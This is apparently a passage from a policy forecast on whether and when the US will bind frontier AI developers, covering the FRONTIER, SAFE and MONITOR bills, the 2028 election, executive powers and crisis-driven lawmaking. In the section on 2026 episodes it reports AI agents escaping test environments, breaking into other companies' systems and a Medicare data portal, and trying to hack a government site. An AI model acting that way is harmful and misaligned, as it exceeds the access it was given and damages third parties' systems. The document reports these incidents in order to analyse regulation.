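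SAFE is the only one of the three with a clear training rule. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim reads this as enough to ban fully automated AI research, which many timeline forecasts depend heavily on. But the draft would only allow CAISI to impose such limits, so an administration that disliked them could choose not to.

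| Bill | Disclosure rules | Release rule | Training rule | Who tests or checks models | Overrides state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July 2026 | Yes | Emergency orders only | Emergency orders only | Licensed outside organisations | Yes, on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER, revised | Yes | Power to block dangerous models | No binding safety standards | Outside organisations | Not stronger ones |
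| SAFE (draft) | Yes | Government standards and power to block | Yes, at CAISI's discretion | Government evaluators inside companies | Not stronger ones |
| MONITOR | Yes | Approval before release | No pacing rule | Outside organisations | Not stronger ones |

### Why the starting date matters

SAFE's emergency power would be available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. It would need to become law by early May 2027 for those measures to take effect by election day in November 2028, or by July 20, 2027, for them to take effect before the next president is inaugurated. Enactment by either date would be very fast for a bill that nobody had formally introduced by early December 2026.

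The defense bill is a more likely vehicle. If SAFE became law as part of that bill in mid-December 2027, its main measures would take effect in June 2029, under a new president. In the invented forecast with a median of January 2030, there is a 43% chance that the milestone has arrived by then. If the law were signed in December 2028, the measures would take effect in mid-2030, by which time the chance is 55%.

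The July FRONTIER Act has a similar lag in its ordinary duties, though its emergency power has no waiting period. If Trump signed it in December 2027, the Commerce Department would have until June 2028 to write its rules, and large developers would have until December 2028 to publish their frameworks. Very large developers would have to hire an outside organisation within a year of Commerce licensing the first one able to take clients, so the deadline would probably fall in the second half of 2029.

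A long delay could make a bill easier to pass. Trump could sign SAFE knowing his successor would have to run most of it. Democrats may also prefer a delay, because without one all three bills would give the new powers to Trump's Commerce Department. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found that Congress gives agencies less discretion under divided government. That suggests a law passed in 2027 would look more like section 8, with its deadlines and required findings, than like SAFE's broad power over the pace of development.

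### The fight over state laws

Preemption is probably the hardest issue to settle. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on an earlier draft by Trahan and Obernolte, which would have overridden state laws for three years. The July bill narrowed preemption to catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets.

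Safety groups dislike the exchange. A coalition letter to Senate leaders, posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for binding federal standards and urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The signatories range from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Maloy also wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

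The three December bills leave stronger state laws alone, which Hashim calls a remarkable shift. This makes Republican support harder to win. Obernolte, the lead Republican on the July bill, was not formally a sponsor of the revised one, although Trahan said they were still talking. A uniform national rule is one of the main things that developers and Republicans friendly to them stand to gain from federal legislation. Without it, Democrats have to win over nine Republican senators with other arguments.

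The companies could also back something weaker. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published in October. Hashim thinks it is weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and would arguably leave the government less able to stop a dangerous release than it is now. His larger worry is that Congress would pass it and consider the matter closed.

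The most likely compromise is fairly close to the July FRONTIER Act. Democrats would get mandatory audits and an emergency power, and Republicans would get a limited override of state laws. The Senate's September draft included a similar trade.

### Two readings of the next Congress

Hashim expects a strong bill to pass within months and thinks that Trump may sign it. There is a decent case for this. Three Republicans backed the July bill, including its emergency power. Sponsors also have a simple argument in the recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and so in line to chair it, has already set out six principles for governing frontier AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).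 The administration's June directive to Anthropic showed that Trump is a less reliable opponent of regulation than he seemed in 2025.

Casey Newton, a technology journalist, recalls that Congress never passed major rules for social media after 2016, despite years of hearings and public anger. Schiff, who wants a law, uses the same history as a warning in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026): "We failed on social media (and still are)." For example, the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91–3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

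Schiff is also encouraged that the biggest AI companies are "clamoring for regulation," but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Mark Zuckerberg publicly asked for new internet rules in 2019 and no comprehensive law followed, partly because supporters of rules in general could still oppose the specific proposals. Anthropic's draft suggests the same could happen with AI.

Newton's comparison has limits, though, because Congress did pass narrower laws. In 2024 it passed the TikTok law as part of a foreign aid package, and in 2025 it passed a law, signed by Trump, that requires platforms to take down intimate images posted without consent. Both laws targeted a specific harm and had bipartisan support. A bill aimed at AI agents that attack other companies' computers might fit that pattern better than a bill to govern the whole industry.

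The record from 2026 supports Newton so far. Saxena (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the bills in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* had reached the House floor. One of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted a committee vote on it in September, with new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*), but LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no action that month, only the bill's referral to committee in July. This record is a poor guide to the House in 2027, because Democrats will take over the floor schedule from Republicans in January. It is a better guide to the Senate, where bipartisan talks stalled under a 60-vote rule that will still be in place.

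### A step-by-step estimate

The calculation below covers the two years of the new Congress and counts only laws that bind frontier developers. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides has promoted, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors. A bill like that would be easier to pass but would not count, because government monitoring does not by itself bind developers.

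The estimate for each step assumes that the bill has survived the previous step. The override figures assume a 10% success rate, in line with Trump's first term.

| | Any binding law | Law with at least an emergency power to halt a model | Law with a standing release or training rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the House | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Then passes the Senate | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Then Trump signs | 70% | 60% | 45% |
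| Signed or overridden | 73% | 64% | 50.5% |
| Becomes law by the end of 2028 | 29% | 18% | 7% |

The columns are nested, so the 29% includes the 18%, which in turn includes the 7%.

The House figures are high because Democrats set the agenda. They are not higher because the majority could save the issue for the presidential campaign, although Trahan has argued in Transformer that voters should not have to wait until 2028. The Senate is the main reason for pessimism. Winning nine Republican votes for an audit law with some preemption seems about an even bet over two years, since the defense bill offers two chances to pass it. Winning nine for licensing, or for limits on how fast a company may improve its models, is much harder while China is the standard counterargument.

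Whether Trump would sign a bill is the hardest part to judge. In 2026 he pulled an order on model reviews and signed another twelve days later, so the probability should not be near 0% or 100%. The table shows a higher probability for a bill that already has the support of nine or more Republican senators, since few of them would vote for something he had loudly condemned.

These inputs could easily be wrong. If the probabilities of the three steps to any binding law were 65%, 35% and 60%, the overall probability would fall to 14%. If they were 90%, 65% and 85%, it would rise to 50%. For a standing release or training rule, similar changes give a range of about 2% to 18%. The central estimate of 29% is close to the one-in-four rate that Binder's research suggests, which is mildly reassuring, although her issues include many that never had a bipartisan bill. A serious accident would raise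 all three probabilities.

LegiScan's "25% progression" for the FRONTIER Act shows how many stages the bill has completed, and every bill starts at 25%, so the figure should not go into the forecast.

For a timeline forecast, the important date is when a rule can first slow someone down. Rules on SAFE's timetable would be in force before Trump leaves office only if the statute were enacted before July 20, 2027. If a fifth of the 7% falls before that date, which is a generous assumption, the chance of this is about 1.4%. An emergency power could take effect much earlier, so the chance that one is in force before he leaves is close to the full 18%. But it would slow nothing until a Commerce Secretary decided to use it, and until January 2029 that secretary will be someone Trump chose.

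## The 2028 presidential election and what a new president could impose

Democrats have roughly a 60% chance of winning the White House in November 2028. A Democratic president would be perhaps twice as likely as a Republican to impose a strict rule on frontier AI, but the chance would still be below one in three. Existing law gives presidents little power over AI training inside the United States, and the tools they could use fastest mostly control who can use a finished model.

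### The chance that the White House changes party

The historical rate depends heavily on which elections a forecaster counts. The table covers the 19 elections from 1952 to 2024, with the same small-sample correction used for the Mexico City policy.

| Reference class | Changes of party | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| All elections | 11 of 19 | 57% |
| No sitting president on the ballot | 7 of 8 | 80% |
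| Same party had held the White House for just one term | 3 of 10 | 33% |

The 2028 election belongs to all three classes. The 80% rate may be too high because most of those open races came after one party had governed for eight years or more, when voters may have wanted a change. The 33% rate is probably too low because a sitting president was running in nine of the ten cases. Only the 2024 election fits both of the narrower classes, and the White House changed party that year.

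The Democrats' midterm victory is weaker evidence about who will win in 2028 than it seems. The president's party also lost both chambers of Congress in the midterms of 1946, 1954, 1994 and 2006, and it kept the White House two years later in all but the last case.

Polls of possible match-ups are also weak evidence of who will win. An Emerson poll reported in August 2026 showed Pete Buttigieg, Gavin Newsom and Jon Ossoff each leading both Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio by a few points, while Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez trailed Vance 44–46 and Rubio 43–48 (Axios, 2026). But the political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien found that even polls taken 300 days before an election have almost no value for predicting the result, and this one came more than 800 days before. Wolf (2026) calls the race the most open since 2008. Neither of the early leaders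 in the 2008 race, Hillary Clinton and Rudy Giuliani, won a nomination.

Prediction markets combine more information, but their errors can persist because a trader who spots a wrong price has to tie up money for two years to profit from it. A forecaster could reasonably average a current market price with the historical rates, which alone average 57%. Trump's low ratings justify raising that slightly, to 60%, and anything from 45% to 70% is defensible.

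### What the contenders have said

Among Republicans, Vance has the best-documented views on AI. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes him as an accelerationist who distrusts Silicon Valley. He thinks heavy regulation could help China and protect the biggest companies from smaller rivals. When AI executives asked for government oversight in September 2026, he said the request felt like a "Trojan horse."

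His distrust of large companies could eventually lead him to support regulation, but so far it has given him a reason to oppose it. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has moved further from Trump. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) lists him among the most vocal Republicans on state regulation of AI.

Democrats talk about AI much more than they used to, though often not about frontier models. Mentions of technology on X by 21 possible contenders nearly quadrupled during 2026, according to an analysis reported by Mills and Curi. The most common technology subjects in the contenders' press releases were data centers and phone bans in schools.

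In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates whether they supported Senator Bernie Sanders's call for AI chief executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control." According to its article *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, none endorsed it and only one answered directly. About half did not respond, including Newsom, Buttigieg and Kamala Harris. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticising the idea, saying "A pause is fine — but then what?" Only Ocasio-Cortez and Representative Ro Khanna had supported any pause on data centers.

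That survey is already somewhat out of date. On September 8, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Within a day, 22 politicians, all but three of them Democrats, responded by calling for legislation, according to a count relayed in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026). Khanna called for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aircraft, with criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models. Buttigieg made the same two comparisons on television and agreed that AI "poses a threat to humanity." Senator Chris Murphy asked for a system that "allows the research to continue."

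Certification is a release rule, and none of these proposals would clearly limit training.

Newsom has the longest record of signing AI laws. He signed California's frontier law in 2025 and two more bills the day after Coxon's resignation, one of them on independent audits. But in 2024 he vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

The table gives a rough chance that each contender, if elected, would put a stringent rule covering all leading developers into force by the end of 2030. It excludes anything Congress enacts before 2029 and any directive to a single company.

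| Contender | Position or record | Chance of a stringent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vance | Suspicious of regulation | 12% |
| Rubio | Serves in an administration that rejects a slowdown | 15% |
| DeSantis | Supports state regulation | 20% |
| Newsom | Signed disclosure laws, vetoed a stricter bill | 27% |
| Buttigieg | Wants regulation like that for aviation or nuclear energy | 30% |
| Khanna | Wants mandatory certification before release | 40% |
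| Ocasio-Cortez | Leads a House bill to pause data centers | 40% |

Weighting these estimates by who seems likely to be nominated gives about a 15% chance of such a rule under a Republican president and 30% under a Democrat. These figures assume that a Democrat would seriously attempt one 60% of the time and a Republican 30%, and that half of the attempts would succeed. Many would fail because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold and the president's limited executive powers. A modest statute with an emergency power to halt models would count as a success.

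Candidates can also change their minds quickly. Axios described Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, as going from promoting data centers to criticizing them within a week in August.

### How much voters care about a slowdown

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Differences in wording probably explain some of the spread. Transformer published its own poll, conducted for its 2028 series, under the headline that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

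*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, found majorities in both parties for mandatory safety standards. An earlier poll by the institute, included in a roundup by the advocacy group Public Citizen, found 73% in favour of mandatory government approval before deployment, with identical support among Democrats and Republicans. The institute was founded to turn public concern about AI into policy, and questions that mention extreme risks but not costs tend to attract support.

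Voters do not clearly associate AI with one party. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September New York Times/Siena poll that gave Republicans a small edge, while a September YouGov poll cited by Mills and Curi found more trust in Democrats.

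Few people vote on AI alone. In response to an open-ended Times/Siena poll question, less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as their most important issue (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026). A president could therefore disappoint most of the public on AI without losing many votes.

Primary voters may push Democratic candidates harder toward AI regulation. 박 (2026), in *美 민주 지지자들, 차기 대선 주자에 'AI 기업 거리두기' 요구*, reports a Hart Research poll of 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early states. It found that 88% wanted candidates to promise a comprehensive AI law in their first year in office, and 83% wanted them to refuse campaign money from AI companies. A group that favours regulation presented the results to party strategists, so the poll was partly meant to influence the candidates. The numbers may still be accurate, but almost any primary voter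 will say yes when asked whether they want a plan.

### Why the gap matters more than the winner

Let p be the chance that a Democrat wins, a the chance of a stringent rule under a Democrat, and b the chance under a Republican. The overall chance of a rule is

pa + (1 − p)b

The election's effect is a − b, the difference between the two parties' probabilities of imposing a rule. If the two probabilities were equal, knowing the winner would not change a forecast of regulation, however likely regulation was.

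With the estimates above, the overall chance is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 15%, or 24%. Suppose the parties converge, so that a falls to 25% and b rises to 20%.

| | Parties apart | Parties converge |
|---|---|---|
| Rule if a Democrat wins | 30% | 25% |
| Rule if a Republican wins | 15% | 20% |
| Gap | 15 points | 5 points |
| Overall chance of a rule | 24% | 23% |

If the parties converge, the overall chance of a rule hardly changes, but the gap between the chances under a Democratic and a Republican president shrinks by two-thirds. After a Democratic win, a forecaster would raise the chance of a rule from 24% to 30% if the parties were apart, but only from 23% to 25% if they had converged. With the parties apart, raising p, the chance of a Democratic win, from 45% to 70% increases the overall chance of a rule only from about 22% to 26%.

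There is some evidence that the two parties are converging on AI policy. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* argues that near-zero federal regulation and a "draconian pause" are both politically unsustainable, which would push presidents of either party towards the middle. Gardels's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* finds Democrats, Republicans and AI companies all warming to a public stake in AI wealth. Such a stake mostly concerns who gets the money, but Sanders's version would also give the government voting shares and board seats in AI companies, with the power to block decisions. Trump called public ownership "very interesting," while Senator Ted Cruz likes the idea of a fund but opposes direct government ownership.

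However, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trump wrote in September of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. A Republican nominee who needs his endorsement may find it hard to campaign for a slowdown, even though many Trump voters are worried. The 15-point gap is a guess, and 5 to 25 points would be reasonable.

### What a president can do without Congress

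Four existing powers could apply to frontier developers, but courts have become less willing to read such powers broadly. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic or political importance, which adds to the effect of *Loper Bright*.

The Defense Production Act lets a president make companies put national defense contracts first and lets the president allocate materials and facilities for defense. A president could try to direct advanced chips to defense work, leaving fewer for commercial training. But the act restricts controls on the civilian market to scarce materials essential to defense, and it does not plainly let officials forbid a company to train a model. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because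 Congress had not authorized the seizure. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This could cover a foreign government's investment in a developer, or a Chinese company's use of American cloud computing. The act is much harder to apply to an American company training a model on its own computers. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the act does not authorise tariffs, so judges would be sceptical of a claim that it authorises limits on domestic training. The act also exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. AI companies would probably argue that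 the exemption protects what their models write.

Export controls are the strongest of the four because the government has already used them to take models off the market. The Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence by writing to it. The law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which is why the June 2026 directive applied to Anthropic's own staff.

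Export law does not cover sales to Americans, so a developer that could verify its customers' status could keep training models and selling them at home. A lasting ban on foreign staff would still slow a company that employs many foreign researchers, but a president would be using a trade law indirectly to do something Congress never clearly authorised. Developers could also raise free-speech claims. In 1999 a federal appeals panel struck down export licensing of encryption code on those grounds, but the court withdrew the ruling for rehearing and the government loosened its rules before a final decision.

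Procurement law lets a president set conditions for companies that sell to the government, so a president could refuse to buy from any AI developer that had not passed a federal safety test. But appeals courts have split over how far this power goes, and several refused to let President Biden require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. A developer could also avoid the test by giving up its federal contracts, which are a small part of the largest companies' revenue.

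Punishing one company through procurement carries legal risk. In early 2026 the Trump administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop limits on military use. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related Pentagon designation while it considered the case.

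None of the four gives a president a secure basis for a general training rule. Export controls could support something close to a release rule, and procurement could support testing requirements that most large developers would accept. A president could also rely on informal pressure, as the Trump administration did when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

### From inauguration to a rule in force

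The dates below assume that stricter AI policy is an early priority for the new president and that no crisis speeds things up.

| Route | Earliest plausible date | More likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Export directive to one company | February 2029 | Spring or summer 2029 |
| Conditions on federal contracts | Summer 2029 | Late 2029 |
| Export rule covering all developers | Summer 2029 | First half of 2030 |
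| Ordinary agency rule | Spring 2030 | 2031 |
| Statute with an emergency power | Late 2029 | Mid-2030 |
| Statute with standing rules and an 18-month delay | Mid-2031 | Late 2031 or 2032 |

The dates for statutes are based on how long other presidents took to pass their main priorities. Trump signed his first tax law 11 months after taking office in 2017. Obama needed 14 months for the Affordable Care Act and 18 for the Dodd-Frank Act, even though he had far larger majorities in Congress than a president is likely to have in 2029. The first-year law that Democratic primary voters want is therefore possible but would be unusually fast.

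Slow confirmations can also delay a new administration. The Senate did not confirm Biden's head of export controls until March 2022, more than 14 months after the inauguration. Acting officials can sign directives, but a White House may hesitate to leave a complicated new rule to them.

Lawsuits can delay a measure or block it before it takes effect. Biden ordered a COVID-19 vaccine requirement for federal contractors in September 2021, and a judge blocked it nationwide that December, before the compliance deadline. An AI company facing a limit on its main product would sue at least as quickly.

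If the new president achieves a stringent rule that covers all the leading developers, a forecaster can therefore assume it will take a median of about 18 months from inauguration. That would be mid-2030, a few months after the median date in the invented forecast. A directive to one company could come more than a year earlier, under a president of either party.

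## Rules adopted after a crisis

After a crisis, even a president who campaigned against regulation may sign strict rules. George W. Bush took office in 2001 promising lighter regulation, but by the end of July 2002 he had signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the most far-reaching corporate reform since the 1930s. Nobody could have forecast either law from the 2000 election.

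### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon explained this pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three streams that mostly run separately: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists have drafted, and the political mood. A policy window opens when the three come together, often after a disaster or an election. It usually closes quickly, so it benefits people who already have a proposal.

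The 1962 drug amendments are a good example. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and by the summer of 1962 his bill had been badly weakened in committee. In July the Washington Post reported how Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress passed a much stronger bill within three months. It required companies to prove that new drugs were effective, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety.

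The drafts in circulation when a crisis hits are therefore important. Until late 2026, no frontier AI bill with serious bipartisan backing contained a standing training rule. The SAFE AI Act now contains one, so a crisis in 2027 could lead Congress to enact the rule even if the crisis had little to do with the speed of AI research.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a disaster had more effect on Congress where organised groups were ready to use it, though attention often led to no new policy.

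Kingdon's theory is hard to test. Michael Jones and colleagues reviewed 311 studies that applied it and found mostly qualitative case studies, which can explain why a policy window opened but rarely show how often windows open. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin tested the effect of crises more directly in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020). In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the affected state introduced about 15% more gun bills. Republican legislatures passed laws that loosened gun restrictions, while Democratic legislatures made no significant change.

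### Twelve crises

The table gives the time from each event to the first major binding response. It includes crises after which Congress passed nothing important, because listing only famous laws would make it seem that every crisis led to one. The last column describes the government when the law passed or, if there was no law, during most of the year after the crisis.

| Crisis | Binding federal response | Lag | Government |
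|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide reports, July 1962 | Drug amendments | 3 months | Unified |
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, March 1979 | No major safety statute, but regulators required new emergency plans | 17 months | Unified |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months | Divided |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | 6 weeks | Divided |
| Enron bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 8 months | Divided |
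| Lehman Brothers collapse, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 22 months | Unified |
| Upper Big Branch mine explosion, April 2010 | No major statute | None | Unified |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, April 2010 | No major safety statute, but a temporary halt to deepwater drilling | 5 weeks | Unified |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, December 2012 | No major statute until 2022 | None | Divided |
| Equifax data breach, September 2017 | No general data-security law | None | Unified |
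| Colonial Pipeline cyberattack, May 2021 | Security directives, then a law on reporting cyber incidents | 3 weeks, then 10 months | Unified |
| East Palestine train derailment, February 2023 | No rail safety law by the end of 2024 | None | Divided |

Six of the twelve crises led to a major statute within two years, with a median lag of about nine months. Only four of those six statutes put strict new requirements on an industry. The other two were the Patriot Act, which mostly expanded the government's own powers, and the law that followed the Colonial Pipeline attack, a disclosure rule that depends on further regulations. Four in twelve is probably too high a rate for crises in general, since all twelve are famous and most industrial accidents are forgotten.

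A second shock can matter more than the first. Sarbanes-Oxley had stalled in the Senate until the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud in June 2002. The Senate passed its bill 97–0 three weeks later.

Agencies moved fastest when they already had the power to act. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licences for most of a year. The Interior Department halted deepwater drilling in 2010, and when a judge blocked the halt a month later, it issued a new one. No agency has comparable authority over AI training. If Congress adopted an emergency power like the one in the July FRONTIER Act, the government could stop a training run within days of a later crisis, whichever party had passed the law.

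### Four episodes in 2026

The first test in 2026 was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model capable of hacking. It alarmed the intelligence community and the cybersecurity industry, according to NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access*. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, writes that Mythos partly inspired the order Trump pulled in May. Trump signed the voluntary order on June 2, and the Commerce Department issued its directive to Anthropic ten days later.

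The second began in July, when an OpenAI test led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the July attack, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). A House Democrat wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune began negotiating a bipartisan bill, though their sources attributed the talks more to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic than to the break-ins.

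In a third episode, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in November 2026. The harm occurred outside the United States, and no specific American rule followed.

The fourth came on September 25, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the information was public and that OpenAI found no sign of a compromise. The research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a crude hack on an Education Department site and failed. It also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI.

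Trump and six companies signed the voluntary accord four days later. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Trump's Super Intelligence Force warned companies in October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. One of its leaders is to build a system for companies to report breaches. The task force's charter, adopted on October 15, gives it until about February 12, 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first official meeting, according to a White House account.

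| Episode | Main federal response | Binding rule by December 5, 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, spring | Voluntary review order, then a directive to Anthropic | Yes, on one company, since lifted |
| Break-ins during tests, from July | Senate inquiry, stalled talks, proposed bill language | No |
| Australian Medicare portal, disclosed in September | None specific to it | No |
| US government sites, disclosed in September | Voluntary accord and a task force soon afterwards | No |

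The last two episodes and Coxon's resignation all became public that month, so it is hard to tell which event prompted the accord. Federal officials responded to the most serious alarm with a binding measure and to the others with voluntary ones.

These episodes were weak focusing events by Birkland's definition. Some did little visible harm, and companies disclosed several weeks or months later, so officials and the public did not learn of them at the same time. Attention also moved on, and in early December congressional hearings concentrated on whether Nvidia's chips had reached China, although the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes Democrats as wanting to go further.

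It is too early to conclude that nothing will come of these incidents. If the Hugging Face attack started with the same 50% chance as the twelve crises of producing a major law within two years, the chance after five months without one would still be about 40%, because only two of the six laws in the table had passed by that point. The better reason for a lower figure is that nobody died in these incidents, and the twelve crises were much worse.

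### The objection on September 29

On September 29, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, but Cruz blocked the request by objecting, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, and required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. The article does not mention a power to block releases, so "mandatory access" describes the requirement better than "mandatory approval."

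One senator could stop the bill only because of the procedure Warner had chosen. Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a request for unanimous consent skips committee work, debate and the vote, and fails if any senator objects. The bill did not yet have a number. If Cruz had stayed silent, it would still have needed to pass the House, where Speaker Mike Johnson would not commit to any legislation, and then survive any veto by Trump. The failed request doesn't show whether 60 senators would have voted for the bill.

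Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that federal standards also had to deal with state laws. He was still working on his own bill with Thune and Klobuchar, but those talks had stalled. Hawley published an article the same day calling for mandatory testing before deployment. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if a "catastrophic event" happened before the election, and otherwise take up AI in the session after it.

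### A model of incidents and rules

A forecaster can treat crises as events that arrive at random. If serious incidents occur at a rate of r per year, and each leads to a binding rule with probability p, then incidents that produce rules arrive at a rate of rp per year. The chance of at least one such rule within t years is

1 − exp(−rpt)

This is the survival formula with a hazard rate of rp. The four episodes of 2026 suggest r = 4, and the table uses that value of r with two values of p. It counts only rules that cover all the leading developers, so it excludes the directive to Anthropic.

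| Period | p = 2% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8% | 18% |
| 2 years | 15% | 33% |
| 4 years | 27% | 55% |

It is hard to tell these values apart from the record so far. Four incidents would produce no rule 92% of the time if p were 2%, 81% of the time if it were 5%, and still 41% of the time if it were 20%. The earlier estimate of a 29% chance of a binding statute in 2027 or 2028 corresponds to a p of about 4%. The two estimates shouldn't be added, because the 29% already allows for the possibility of a crisis.

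Disasters need a separate term from ordinary incidents. If a disaster as serious as the twelve historical crises happens once a decade on average and has a 50% chance of leading to a binding rule, it adds 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, to the yearly rate. With p at 2% for ordinary incidents, that is more than half as much as they contribute combined, and it raises the chance of a rule within four years from 27% to 41%.

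The model's weakest assumptions are that incidents occur at a constant rate and that p stays fixed. Incidents may become more common as AI agents do more work. If there were four in the first year and eight in the second, the two-year figure for p = 2% would be 21% instead of 15%. p may rise if public anger accumulates, as it did between Enron and WorldCom, or fall if people get used to such news.

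Laws also take time to pass, and with a nine-month lag, an incident would have to happen by about April 2028 to produce one before the next inauguration. Counting only new incidents in 2027 and 2028, this lowers the two-year figure for p = 5% from 33% to 22%.

### Crises and control of Congress

In the historical cases, Congress passed a major statute after three of the five crises under divided government and three of the seven under unified government. These samples are far too small to show that divided government helps, but they fit Mayhew's argument that important laws pass under both.

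Control of Congress still affects how it responds to a crisis. From January 2027, Democrats will set the agenda, and they have several drafts ready. House Democrats have also considered a select committee on AI with subpoena power, LaCasse reports, though members of existing committees may resist giving up jurisdiction. Hearings could keep an incident in the news long enough for a bill to advance. Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, but he will still be able to object to unanimous-consent requests.

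Trump can still refuse to sign a bill. When reporters asked him on September 29 why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." A crisis before 2029 is therefore more likely to lead to another directive to a single company than to a statute.

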